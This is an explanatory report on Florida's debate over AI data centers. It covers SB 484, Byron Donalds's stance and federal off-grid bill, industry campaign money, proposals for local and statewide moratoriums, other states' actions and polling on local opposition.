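The $67 million estimate looks less certain under Florida's tax rules. The state constitution limits a city's general property tax to $10 per $1,000 of taxable value, so Auburndale would need an average of at least $6.7 billion of taxable property at the site to collect that much, and more at a lower tax rate. Expensive AI servers could reach that value, but only if the company kept replacing them. The estimate may also include other revenue, such as a city tax on electricity. Auburndale could ask the developer for the assumed tax rate, equipment values and replacement schedule.

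Loudoun taxes computer equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, far above its rate for homes. A Florida county can't set a special high rate for servers. Loudoun's revenue also pays for schools, which have separate taxes in Florida.

Even in Loudoun, revenue from computer equipment fell about $60 million short of its forecast in fiscal 2021. JLARC found that data centers' share of local revenue ranged from less than 1 percent to 31 percent in the Virginia communities it examined, so Loudoun is exceptional. In March 2025, Loudoun stopped allowing data centers automatically in certain zones, where developers now need approval from elected supervisors.

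### The state's study

For the study that SB 484 requires by July 1, 2027, the Legislature's research office, the Office of Program Policy Analysis and Government Accountability (OPPAGA), has to hire independent researchers. They must examine:

- economic development and tax revenue at the state, regional or local level;
- the use of land, water and other natural resources;
- energy use and its effects on costs and rates;
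- public health and safety.

The study must also identify issues unique to Florida, and it goes to the governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers. Carlton Fields says unfavorable findings could lead to further restrictions.

The law does not specifically mention noise or house prices, though the researchers could include them. The 2025 tax law separately added the sales-tax exemption to the incentives that OPPAGA and the state's economists regularly evaluate. Their review could show how much the exemption costs, but estimating how many companies would have come to Florida without it will be harder.

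## Why did Byron Donalds oppose a statewide moratorium, and what did he offer instead?

Donalds argued that a statewide moratorium would send investment elsewhere and that Florida law already protected electric bills and water. He proposed to allow data centers that met certain conditions and to let local communities refuse them. He also introduced a bill in Congress that would require data centers to get all their electricity and water from private sources. The bill is much stricter than anything he has proposed for Florida, and it has made no visible progress.

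### From the June advertisement to the Clearwater speech

Early in his campaign, Donalds mostly described data centers as an opportunity. He said that "Florida should lead" on AI, according to WUSF's *Sarasota's property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026). The Capitolist's *David Jolly Calls for Statewide Halt on New Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that he also cited the state's available land as a reason to welcome them.

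By June he was talking more about protecting residents. In an advertisement that month, he told Floridians they did not want to pay for AI data centers, "and when I'm governor, you won't", according to Commander. He warned that companies would not build data centers in Florida if they failed to protect "our pocketbooks or our people", Jacksonville Today (2026) reported. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that he also said in Miami that he preferred state regulation of AI and data centers to the national framework President Trump wanted.

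Donalds had political reasons to change his emphasis. In *Donalds promises insurance cuts, defends data centers as race pivots to November*, Saunders reports that a Gallup survey released in May found that 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. Two of his Republican primary opponents also wanted to go further than Donalds did. Paul Renner supported a temporary statewide pause, and James Fishback wanted a ban.

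On July 20 Donalds announced his federal bill, the Protecting Ratepayers Act. He told the Associated Press that companies building data centers were "more than willing" to pay the utility costs (Brown, 2026, *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water*). He said that as governor he would focus on making data centers more efficient and moving them away from population centers.

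In Clearwater that same week, Donalds said he opposed a statewide moratorium but supported cities and states that regulate large data centers to protect water supplies and hold down electric bills (Newborn, 2026, *Byron Donalds opposes a statewide moratorium on data centers*). This position leaves room for pauses like Pasco's, since a county moratorium is a form of local regulation.

### His reasons, and how well they hold up

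In a Jacksonville radio interview on August 3, published as Jacksonville Today's *Q&A* (2026), Donalds said candidates who proposed moratoriums or bans had not "done their homework". Later that month, after winning the primary, he told Saunders that "capital goes where it's valued" and that companies take the word "moratorium" as a sign that Florida may not be the place to do business. He sees data centers as necessary infrastructure for aerospace, medicine and government services as well as AI.

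His case depends heavily on what Florida law already does, and he overstated some of it.

Donalds said in the interview that under SB 484, household bills "cannot go up" because of a hyperscale data center. He had made a similar claim on X on July 22, which the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated Half True. Mark McNees, a Florida State University professor, told the site that the law "directs a process, not a result" (Putterman, 2026, *Donalds says FL law will prevent electric bill hikes from data centers*). The law covers four investor-owned utilities that serve about 75 percent of Floridians. Donalds's spokesman, Gates McGavick, said the campaign expected city-owned utilities and cooperatives to "follow suit", but the law does not require them to.

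Donalds also said that bills rose in Virginia because, unlike Florida, it is "not a regulated utility state". That is wrong, because a state commission sets the rates of Virginia's main utilities. The important difference is that Virginia belongs to PJM, the regional grid where data centers have pushed up the price of power plant capacity for everyone. Donalds therefore has a point that Florida is less exposed to sudden price increases, but state regulation alone would not keep bills from rising.

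Donalds estimated that Florida's grid has 5 gigawatts of spare power, enough for five 1-gigawatt data centers. He treated this as a natural limit, reasoning that a 10-gigawatt project would raise everyone's costs and the state would not allow it. The Auburndale project at its full size and the Fort Meade project would together need 1.9 gigawatts, more than a third of the spare power he estimated. Florida's growing population will need some of the spare power too, and utilities have to keep a reserve for very hot days and breakdowns.

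Donalds said data centers need the same water permits as golf courses and beverage bottlers. That is true of data centers that pump their own water, but most buy it from a public system and don't need such a permit.

He also seemed to describe a one-mile separation between data centers and residential neighborhoods as an existing rule. Florida has no such rule, and legislators removed the required distances from SB 484 before passing it. As a proposal, one mile would be much stricter than the 500 feet in the House's unsuccessful bill.

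### What the federal bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Ratepayers Act* (2026) applies to any private entity that owns, operates or maintains a data center with a power demand of 5 MW or more, or plans to do so within five years. It does not cover government data centers.

The federal bill takes its definition of a data center from a 2007 energy law, which does not mention AI. It would cover a bank's data center, or a colocation center that rents space to hospitals, if the center were large enough. The size threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 484. David Miltenberger's proposed 19.9 MW building in Pasco is too small for Florida's special electricity and water rules, but it would need its own power plant under the federal bill.

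The requirements would start 180 days after the bill became law. From then on, each data center would have to get:

- all its energy, including backup energy, from sources that are separate from the electric grid;
- all its water, including backup water, from sources that are separate from the public water system.

The power plant could be on the site or elsewhere, as long as it did not draw on the grid. Most large sites would probably use gas turbines or engines, perhaps with batteries and solar panels. They would also need spare generators, because they could not use grid power when one failed. For example, a 100 MW data center using 25 MW turbines would need four running. Its owner might buy a fifth to cover maintenance and a sixth in case another broke down, for a total of 150 MW.

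A data center could drill a well or draw water from a river or pond, and even its restrooms would need a private supply. The bill does not define "public water system", so it is unclear whether a data center could use a city's reclaimed water. If it could not, the bill would conflict with SB 484's reclaimed-water requirement.

Existing data centers would have the most trouble complying. Florida has more than 100, according to Putterman, although many may be below 5 MW. Those above 5 MW would have about six months to leave the grid, but large gas turbines have recently taken years to be delivered. The bill has no waivers or extensions. It also names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalties, so it would need substantial additions before it could work as law.

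Donalds introduced the bill, H.R. 9777, on July 20, according to U.S. House of Representatives records. In early September it had no cosponsors or recorded votes, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. It will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, two days before Donalds is due to become governor.

### How the bill differs from Trump's pledge

Donalds presented his bill as a way to turn Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the pledge at the White House on March 4. In July Trump extended it to more than 200 others, including governors, developers and power providers, according to w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers* (2026).

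The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists five commitments. The companies agree to:

1. "build, bring, or buy" enough new power for their data centers and pay its full cost;
2. pay for all the new power lines and other grid upgrades their sites need;
3. negotiate separate rates with utilities, and pay them whether or not they use the power;
4. hire and train local workers;
5. help keep the grid reliable, including by sharing their backup power during shortages where possible.

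Most of these commitments assume that the data center stays connected to the grid. For example, a company without utility service has no utility rate to negotiate. One section of the bill would therefore make much of the pledge irrelevant, even though another section would make the pledge law. A data center might still be able to send power to the grid in an emergency, because the bill bars it only from taking power.

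It is also unclear what giving the pledge "the full force and effect of law" would do. The bill refers to Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The proclamation's introduction says AI companies "must pay" the full cost of their energy, but its two operative paragraphs only declare the pledge national policy and record that seven companies accepted it. A court would have to decide whether those words imposed duties on anyone, including companies that never signed.

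Brown reported that the voluntary pledge may not be legally enforceable. Another bill in Congress is meant to fix that without removing data centers from the grid. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Tampa Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) on June 18. It would create a federal standard for recovering the full added cost of upgrades from the large customers that need them. Castor argued that data centers, "not families, not farmers, not small businesses", should pay for the power and upgrades that data centers need, according to her office's *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026).

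That bill has advanced from committee, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. However, it would amend a 1978 law whose standards state regulators normally must consider but can decline to adopt.

| Measure | Who it covers | Electricity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 484 | Customers of investor-owned utilities with a peak of 50 MW or more | Can use the grid but must pay the full cost of service | Florida law since May |
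| Trump's pledge | Companies that sign | Can use the grid but agree to pay for new power and upgrades | Voluntary |
| Donalds's bill (H.R. 9777) | Private data centers of 5 MW or more, new and existing | Cannot use the grid | Introduced July 20 |
| Evans and Castor's bill (H.R. 9340) | Large electricity customers | Can use the grid, with a federal standard for charging them for upgrades | Advanced from committee |

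Donalds's federal bill does not fit well with his plans for Florida. The bill would bar private data centers of 5 MW or more from using the grid, even if it had power to spare. Two weeks later, he told his radio audience that Florida could supply several hyperscale sites from the grid. He also described the bill on X as similar to SB 484, which lets data centers stay on the grid if they pay their costs. He has not publicly proposed an off-grid requirement in state law, so SB 484 is a better guide than the federal bill to how he would govern.

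### Would private power protect household bills?

Private power would prevent the most direct form of cost shifting from a new data center. The local utility would not build a plant or power lines for it, so the utility's other customers would owe nothing if the data center closed early. This protects customers better than a tariff, which depends on accurate cost studies and enough collateral.

But households would lose any surplus that a data center on the grid might pay toward the utility's fixed costs. The need for spare generators would also increase competition for gas turbines.

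Forcing existing data centers off the grid could raise bills, because other customers might have to cover the remaining cost of the plants and lines that utilities have already built for them. Partly because of this risk, Duke Energy Florida wants two years' notice before a large customer leaves, but the bill would allow only 180 days. The effect would vary by region. In PJM, where power is scarce, the departure of large data centers could lower prices for everyone else.

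Donalds said the existing grid is outdated and "not prepared to take on the power demands" of data centers without affecting people's wallets, according to his office's *Donalds Introduces the Protecting Ratepayers Act*. He also expects the industry to accept the cost. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, was more skeptical about the companies' motives. He told Brown that they normally push for the best deals they can get from utilities, and that any willingness to pay more reflects their fear of being "run out of town or banned".

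Supporters could add that a private plant may be faster than waiting for a utility to build one. That is a good reason to allow private power, but not to require a data center to leave a grid that has room for it.

### Gas, air and groundwater

Private power would not increase gas use as much as it may seem, because Florida's utilities already get about three-quarters of their electricity from gas. The main difference is efficiency. A large modern plant burns roughly 7 cubic feet of gas per kWh, while the smaller turbines and engines common at private sites need about 9. For a data center that uses 100 MW all year:

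- 100,000 kW × 8,760 hours = 876 million kWh
- at 7 cubic feet per kWh, about 6.1 billion cubic feet of gas
- at 9 cubic feet per kWh, about 7.9 billion cubic feet of gas

The private plant would use nearly 30 percent more gas in this example, although the gap would be smaller after counting the electricity lost in a utility's power lines. A very large campus could avoid most of the difference by building its own efficient plant.

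Location matters more for air quality. A utility's plant may be many miles from the data center, but an on-site plant would release pollution near the data center's neighbors all year. The 100 MW plant in this example would emit about 35 metric tons of nitrogen oxides a year with good catalytic controls, and could emit ten times as much with only basic low-emission burners. The bill sets no emission limits, so residents would depend on existing air permits.

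This dispute has already happened in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI, which signed Trump's pledge, began running gas turbines at its data center in 2024. The county health department did not issue a permit for 15 of them until July 2025, after residents and environmental groups had complained for months about pollution and the lack of permits. In Florida, the DeSoto project is the closest to what Donalds's bill would require because its developer plans to run it on its own gas turbines, but many residents there still opposed it.

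The water requirement is harder to defend. Data centers that now use public water would need another source, and in much of Florida the obvious one is a well into the Floridan aquifer, which also supplies many public systems. Switching to a private well would free some of the city's pipe and treatment capacity, but it would not leave more water in the aquifer.

The bill would give regulators more control over the largest sites in Florida, because a data center with its own well would need a state permit. Donalds responds to concerns about water by saying that newer data centers either cool with air or recycle water in a closed loop. If they do, the source of the water matters much less, but the bill does not require either method.

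### The AI industry's money

The largest known AI-linked contribution came from Leading the Future, a national political committee that supports candidates favorable to AI. On March 4, it gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee registered the month before. American Mission Florida then spent $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, WUSF reported. Leading the Future has said it will spend a total of $5 million on his campaign.

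Leading the Future's main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $25 million, and the firm's two founders, who gave $12.5 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. In its federal report for January to March, Leading the Future (2026) listed $25.2 million in receipts, $13.4 million in spending and $51.1 million left at the end of March.

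Estimates of the industry's support for Donalds depend on which donors are counted. Jolly's campaign put it at nearly $5 million. Seeking Rents, a newsletter by the journalist Jason Garcia, estimated more than $5 million in July. It later estimated about $5.8 million, including the $3 million from Leading the Future, but that figure counts utilities and development companies as well as AI investors. Donalds had raised more than $100 million by August, according to his radio interviewer, so this support was important but far from his main source of money.

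Jolly, who wanted a statewide pause, said Donalds "has been bought by too many special interests, including data centers". Donalds rejected the general charge in the radio interview, saying he was "not bought and paid for by anybody". He said he tells donors his plans for Florida and does not ask what policies they want. He told Jolly on X that a data center project could not go ahead in Florida without protections for ratepayers and the environment.

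The filings show who donated, but not whether the money changed Donalds's views. He has supported light regulation since he entered politics, which could explain both his position and the donations. His federal bill would also be very expensive for some of the companies his donors own or invest in. But the bill has no cosponsors, so it costs them little, and his Florida policy would let them build and use the grid.

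### The promise to let communities refuse

Donalds had promised local control before the election. On September 3, LkldNow, a Lakeland news site, asked him about the city's recent moratorium on data center proposals. He replied that if local governments and communities did not want a data center, "then they will not have a data center".

Three days earlier, Trump had taken almost the opposite position. He wrote that the only reason for a community to refuse data centers was that it wanted to end up "backwards and poor", according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). Trump had endorsed Donalds early in the race, so this was a significant disagreement, although Donalds did not present it as one.

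After beating Jolly on November 3, Donalds wrote on X that he was committed to what he had said during the campaign: "If a local community says no data center, then no data center." He added that Florida would protect water, electric bills and residential neighborhoods.

A Florida governor can't cancel a city's zoning approval or building permit, so Donalds would have to keep the promise in other ways. The easiest way would be to veto any bill that reduced local control over data centers. He could also ask legislators to exempt data center rules from SB 180. Donalds told LkldNow that local control is already state law, but the law is clear only for the largest sites. Without an exemption, a county could refuse to consider a 20 MW data center and then lose in court.

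As governor, Donalds would have some influence over water because the governor appoints the board of the Southwest Florida Water Management District. Under a rule change last year, the Fort Meade project's water use needs the board's approval at a public meeting, according to the Miami Herald. Board members could ask hard questions about the developer's water estimates, but they could not legally refuse the permit because of public opposition alone.

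The governor also appoints the members of the Public Service Commission from a list of nominees, but the commission has no authority over where a company can build. The Department of Commerce can criticize a project, as its secretary did in Fort Meade. Donalds could also tell the department not to use SB 180 against local data center rules, but private companies could still sue.

### Auburndale as the test

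In 2023, Auburndale approved zoning that allows a data center, and hundreds of residents now object. Donalds's phrase "local community" could mean the city government, which has not rejected the project, or the residents. If he meant the residents, he would have to work against a decision by their elected commissioners, which is hard to describe as local control.

Fishback, Donalds's former primary opponent, asked him in a November 12 letter to side with the residents, tell the City Commission that he opposes the project, and use his full authority as governor to stop it. According to the letter, as reported in The Center Square's *Fishback calls on Donalds to oppose Auburndale data center*, more than 100 homes and two schools with about 1,300 students are within a mile of the site. If that is accurate, the site fails the one-mile test that Donalds described in August.

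Donalds's federal bill could make the project worse for those neighbors. The developer says it will pay all its electricity costs, which suggests it plans to buy power from a utility. The bill would require it to use private power instead, and a 350 MW gas plant on or near the 75-acre site would add noise and pollution close to the schools.

He has little formal power over the project. The developer's water estimate is low enough that the project may not need its own water permit, and converting two warehouses under existing zoning does not require a plan amendment, which the state would review. Aubrey Jewett, the University of Central Florida political scientist, told Newsweek that Donalds could speak against the project now and encourage local officials to listen to residents. Persuasion might work, because some city officials already have doubts. Vice Mayor Jordan Helms said the project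 had gone from an initial concept to permit applications in 45 days, faster than any other he had seen, and that the city might need to revisit its land use rules.

Donalds does not appear to have taken a public position on Auburndale by early December. His team did not immediately respond to The Center Square. Newsweek contacted his transition team, and his campaign twice in mid-November, but reported no reply. Legislative leaders do not appear to have responded publicly to his promise either. The next regular session begins on March 2, 2027, so a new state law would probably come too late to affect the company's pending plans.

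## What would a statewide moratorium do that county pauses do not?

A statewide moratorium could cover Florida's cities and the roughly 49 counties that appear to have no pause. A moratorium passed by the Legislature would also avoid the legal doubt that SB 180 creates for local pauses. In July, David Jolly, the Democratic candidate for governor, called for a moratorium without specifying its length or a size threshold. Only New York appears to have adopted a statewide pause, and that pause is too recent to show much about its effects.

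### What Jolly proposed

Jolly, a former congressman, told a rally in Lakeland on July 14 that he favored a moratorium on building data centers, according to The Ledger's *David Jolly calls for halt on construction of data centers*. He gave three reasons:

- Florida lacks the necessary environmental protections, partly because Republican governors erased growth-management rules from the 1980s.
- The state lacks labor protections, and the economic benefits do not justify the investment.
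- AI raises concerns about privacy and safety.

A pause could give legislators time to deal with the first two. It would do little about privacy, because a company can process Floridians' data in any state.

The Capitolist reported that Jolly wanted the halt to last "until Florida has a responsible plan". That condition has no deadline, so the pause could have lasted one legislative session or several years. He referred to "AI data centers", but many buildings hold servers for both AI and other work, so a law would have needed to define the term.

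He also talked about stopping construction, while most county pauses stop applications and approvals. Taken literally, that would have halted projects that already had permits, and their owners could have claimed vested rights.

By September he had gone further. Perry (2026), in *David Jolly*, reported that he thought a complete ban should be "on the table".

Two Republicans also wanted statewide action. Paul Renner supported a temporary pause, while James Fishback wanted a ban and made data centers central to his primary campaign against Donalds, according to Fortune (2026). Governor DeSantis preferred to leave the choice to local governments. His December 2025 proposals would have let them ban data centers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis Announces Proposed Citizens Bill of Rights* (2025).

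The House's unsuccessful bill would have let the governor and Cabinet block individual projects without stopping all of them, according to E&E News' *Newly filed Florida bill would push DeSantis' efforts to curb data centers*.

### Could a governor order one?

Perry reported that Jolly had promised to issue a moratorium if elected. A Florida governor probably could not impose the one Jolly described without the Legislature, because cities and counties control zoning and building permits.

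A governor has more influence over state permits, but Florida law sets deadlines for deciding them. An agency generally has to approve or deny a complete application within 90 days, or the applicant can usually treat the permit as approved. SB 484 also requires a water management district to issue a data center's water permit if the project meets the legal tests. A governor who told agencies to hold applications for a year would be telling them to break these rules.

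The Florida Supreme Court limited this kind of order in Whiley v. Scott (2011), holding that Governor Rick Scott had exceeded his authority when he suspended agencies' rulemaking by executive order. Legislators later strengthened the governor's control over agencies but did not remove the permit deadlines. A governor can suspend some state rules in a declared emergency, but a court might not accept that data center proposals are an emergency.

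The Legislature could pass a moratorium that covered local and state approvals. Donalds could veto it, and legislators would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

### What a state law would add

Unlike the county pauses, a state law could apply inside city limits, including in Auburndale and Fort Meade, where two of the largest data centers are proposed. It could also cover data centers below 50 MW with much less legal risk, because SB 180 restricts local governments, not the Legislature. Developers would follow one definition and one end date instead of about 18.

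A statewide moratorium would not automatically stop the projects that have escaped county pauses. Legislators would have to decide whether it would cover pending applications and approved projects. If they exempted both, the Auburndale project might be able to continue, as it could under the city's proposed moratorium.

### The arguments for a statewide pause

Progress Florida, an advocacy group, is asking the Legislature to pause new data centers until the state has stronger protections. The group argues in its petition, *Take Action*, that the issue is "too big to be tackled piecemeal". The case for a statewide pause depends on four claims.

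#### Developers can move to a county without a pause

If one county stops accepting applications, a company can look for land in another. Each pause could increase the pressure on counties that have none. This is plausible because developers already approach several utilities about the same project while they compare sites.

No public report appears to show a developer moving a project to another Florida county because of a pause. The developers that withdrew proposals at Holder and in Lakeland do not appear to have announced replacement sites.

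This is weak evidence that developers stay put, because most of the pauses are only a few months old and companies can keep their site searches confidential for a year. But a large data center needs a big parcel near strong power lines, and a developer that has found one may prefer waiting 12 months to starting the land, power and zoning work again elsewhere.

#### Aquifers and power grids cross county lines

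A county studies a data center's effects within its own borders. Five counties could each approve one site that seemed manageable, but the five sites together could put too much demand on an aquifer or a utility. Progress Florida wants the state to examine this combined demand before more projects go ahead.

The group says a single large data center can use as much electricity as 100,000 homes and millions of gallons of water a day. At the Florida average of 13,248 kWh a year per home, the electricity figure works out as follows:

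- 100,000 × 13,248 kWh = about 1.3 billion kWh a year
- 1.3 billion kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = about 151 MW

Several proposed sites would exceed 151 MW. A site of that size would need nearly 2 million gallons of water a day if it relied entirely on evaporative cooling.

Opponents of a pause can reply that the regional water management districts and the PSC, rather than counties, manage aquifers and the grid. The PSC reviews the major utilities' ten-year plans for power plants. If those bodies have underestimated the combined demand, the Legislature could order better forecasts without stopping construction. A pause would be more useful if companies were likely to sign binding contracts before the forecasts were ready.

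#### Small counties lack expertise

Palm Beach County can afford consultants, while DeSoto County's planning staff did not have time for a normal review of the project there. *NY Just Passed a Moratorium on Data Centers*, a petition by supporters of New York's legislation, similarly described rural volunteer planning boards as overwhelmed by billion-dollar companies.

A pause gives a small county more time, but it does not provide engineers to check a developer's claims. The state could pay for technical reviews or publish a model ordinance without imposing a moratorium. Counties are already copying from one another. When Santa Rosa's commissioners asked for a draft, they could use the measures in Clay, Nassau and Hernando as examples, Averhart reported. Copying saves legal work, but it does not help a county determine whether a developer's estimate of noise or water use is right.

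#### The state has not finished its study

The next regular legislative session should end about two months before the state's study is due in July 2027. Unless the researchers finish early or legislators hold a special session, the Legislature will not be able to use the findings until 2028.

This is a good reason to delay the largest projects, because their approvals are hard to reverse. A better rule adopted in 2028 might not apply to a project that already has a development agreement, as Fort Meade's does.

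Opponents of a statewide moratorium can reply that Florida already has rules for electricity costs and water, that legislators can tighten them later, and that large projects take years to build. But a project can gain legal protection well before it opens, so slow construction does not remove the problem.

### The arguments against one

#### Communities want different things

Fort Meade's commissioners approved a 1,200 MW project, while Pasco's refused to exempt anything above 2.5 MW from their county's pause. A statewide pause would support Pasco's decision but overrule Fort Meade's. Donalds avoids that conflict by promising to let each community refuse data centers.

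A city's approval of a data center can also affect neighboring communities, which may share its aquifer, roads and electric utility but have no vote on the project. Legislators could let counties opt out of a statewide pause, but developers could then move to those counties, which the pause was meant to prevent.

#### Some communities want the revenue

Jenn Pellegrino, president of the advocacy group Defend Forgotten America Action, said Citrus County's moratorium would "shut the door on billions of dollars in private investment" and hundreds of well-paid jobs. She cited the Fort Meade project as one that would bring its city hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Floridian's *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons*.

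Nobody had publicly announced a data center in Citrus, so its pause was not known to be turning away billions of dollars. The argument applies better to Auburndale, where the developer forecasts an average of $67 million a year in tax revenue. The city would get that money a year later if a one-year pause only delayed the project, but would lose all of it if the developer left. Fewer permanent jobs are at stake than Pellegrino suggests, judging by Virginia, where a typical data center building employs about 50 people.

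#### Investment may go to other states

Donalds argues that companies take a moratorium as a sign to invest elsewhere. The industry was uneasy about Florida before Jolly's proposal. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, called the state's approach "very much markedly different", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration*.

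The claim that a statewide pause would drive investment out of Florida and the claim that developers will move between counties both assume that companies can change sites easily. If they can, a statewide pause would stop them from moving within Florida but might send them to Georgia or Alabama. If they can't, Florida has less investment to lose, but fewer developers would get around county pauses by moving. Moving to another county is easier than moving to another state, since a company can often keep the same utility, so both claims could be partly right.

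Other states are also becoming less welcoming to data centers. Levy (2026), in *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics*, reported in August that more governors were changing their positions or acting against them. A company that left Florida might face similar restrictions in the next state it chose.

National estimates do not show how much investment a pause would cost. *Data Center Legislation* (2026), the law firm McGuireWoods' guide for developers, cites an estimate by the research group Data Center Watch that local opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. The estimate dates from 2025, so it does not include the effect of the 2026 moratoriums. It also combines canceled projects with delayed ones that may still open.

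#### Florida already has a law on costs

Opponents of a moratorium say SB 484 already deals with the main concern, electric bills. FSU College of Law's *Florida in the National Landscape* notes that Florida began with a regulatory framework and preserved local control over land, whereas New York began with a pause.

The law's tariff rules cover only investor-owned utilities, and their effect depends largely on the details of each tariff. A short pause on new electricity contracts until the PSC approved those details would address this problem more precisely than halting construction, but it would not help with noise or location.

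### What other states have done

By June 2026, 14 states had considered a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud*. McGuireWoods later counted at least 15. North Dakota legislative staff noted in a memo that most such bills failed to advance.

#### New York

New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on June 4. The vote was 44-16 in the Senate and 102-39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

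Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it right away. On July 14 she issued an executive order covering data centers that can use 50 MW or more. It pauses only discretionary permits from the state's environmental department, such as some air, water and wetlands permits. Local approvals can continue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). A large project that needs only local permits may therefore avoid the pause.

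The order covers projects that were already waiting for a state permit on July 14. It exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

McGuireWoods describes New York's pause as lasting up to a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, which Hochul expects to take about a year.

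New York's pause has been in effect for less than five months, and no published study appears to show its effect on electric bills, water or investment. By December 31, state officials must hold a technical conference on connecting data centers to the grid. They must publish a proposal by February 12, 2027.

Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) suggested that other governors could copy Hochul's use of executive power. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine said it was unsettled whether Hochul had the authority to suspend permits this way. A similar order would be harder to defend in Florida because of the state's permit deadlines. The order also might not affect a project like Auburndale's, which may need few state permits, although its backup generators could require one.

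#### Maine

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, which would have covered data centers of more than 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24 because it would have disrupted jobs at a project already underway, according to Reuters' *A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026). The bill did not exempt the project, a $550 million redevelopment in the town of Jay.

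After legislators failed to override the veto, Mills signed a law that excludes data centers from certain state tax incentives and created a council to recommend long-term policy. Florida legislators would face the same question about exemptions because several large projects already have local support or approvals.

#### Texas and Pennsylvania

Lawyers differ in how they describe Texas Governor Greg Abbott's August 3 order. McGuireWoods calls it a moratorium on new grid connections during an audit. The FSU College of Law describes an audit of data centers as they go through the connection process and does not mention a halt. Texas should not count as a second statewide moratorium without clearer evidence that connections have stopped.

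Pennsylvania gave local governments more power instead. Governor Josh Shapiro's August 18 order bars the state from issuing permits for a data center until the developer has all its local approvals. Projects above 25 MW face further requirements, including paying for the power plants and grid upgrades they need. McGuireWoods says the order may work as a moratorium in places where local officials refuse to approve anything.

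This approach resembles Donalds's promise that a community can say no, but adds a legal mechanism. Florida's Legislature could adopt a similar rule without pausing projects that communities want.

| State | Action in 2026 | Projects covered | Status by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Governor paused some state permits on July 14 | 50 MW or more | In force as far as is known; no fixed end date |
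| Maine | Governor vetoed a moratorium on April 24 | More than 20 MW | Failed; state created an advisory council |
| Texas | Governor ordered an audit on August 3 | Data centers seeking grid connections | Unclear whether connections stopped |
| Pennsylvania | Governor required local approval before state permits on August 18 | All data centers, with extra rules above 25 MW | No moratorium |

Some states have used the word "moratorium" for a pause on tax breaks. Arizona stopped granting new data center tax incentives for three years, and Illinois and Ohio also suspended new incentives. Companies can still build in those states, so these measures should be counted separately from construction moratoriums.

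More statewide pauses are possible in 2027. LeRoy wrote that many candidates who won in November had called for moratoriums, especially in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Ohio may also hold a vote in 2027 on banning data centers that need 25 MW or more.

### What Floridians told pollsters

Polls show that most Floridians do not want a data center nearby, but the published results do not include a question about a statewide pause.

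The clearest Florida result comes from the University of North Florida's *UNF Poll* (2026), which asked respondents about building an AI data center in their local area. Interviewers first told them that supporters cite AI development and local revenue, while opponents worry about energy costs and the environment. Opposition was 84 percent among Democrats, 76 percent among independents and others, and 52 percent among Republicans.

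The James Madison Institute, a free-market research group in Tallahassee, found less opposition that month. Padgett (2026), in *New Poll*, reported results from two differently worded questions:

| Poll and dates | Sample | Question | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of North Florida, July 8–17 | 848 likely voters | Building an AI data center in the local area | 28% | 68% |
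| James Madison Institute, July 20–26 | 1,400 registered voters | Florida taking steps to attract data center investment | 40% | 49% |
| James Madison Institute, July 20–26 | 1,400 registered voters | County commission approving a data center in the area | 30% | 48% |

The margin of error was 3.8 percentage points for the university's poll and 2.6 for the institute's. The wording may explain some of the difference in opposition. The university asked about an "AI data center", while the institute's introduction described data centers as serving the internet and cloud computing as well as AI (James Madison Institute, *JMI July 2026 Marginals*, 2026). More than a fifth of the institute's respondents chose neither approval nor rejection by their county commission, while 4 percent gave no opinion in the university's poll.

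Change Research's *Deep Dive into Florida* (2026), an earlier survey published in May, found even stronger opposition, with 79 percent of voters against building AI centers in Florida and 14 percent in favor. Only 25 percent supported what the pollster called Donalds's plan to put them mostly in rural areas to create jobs. Naming a candidate can make people answer according to their party, so that figure is a poor measure of support for rural sites.

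Nationally, opposition to a local data center rose 12 points in four months, to 61 percent, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*. Its survey of 1,320 adults ran from June 16 to July 19.

A person can oppose a data center nearby and still think other communities should be free to accept one. Oregon pollsters who asked directly about a pause found that 66 percent of voters supported temporarily blocking construction of AI data centers, including 77 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans (OPB, 2026). Florida has a larger share of Republicans than Oregon, so support there could be lower.

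### The November votes

In November, voters around the country approved 44 of 45 local measures to restrict data centers, with an average of 77 percent in favor, according to LeRoy. An earlier Ballotpedia headline put the count at 40 of 41. These results come from places where someone had organized a vote, so the average does not show how the whole country would have voted. The measures also restricted development only locally, not across a state.

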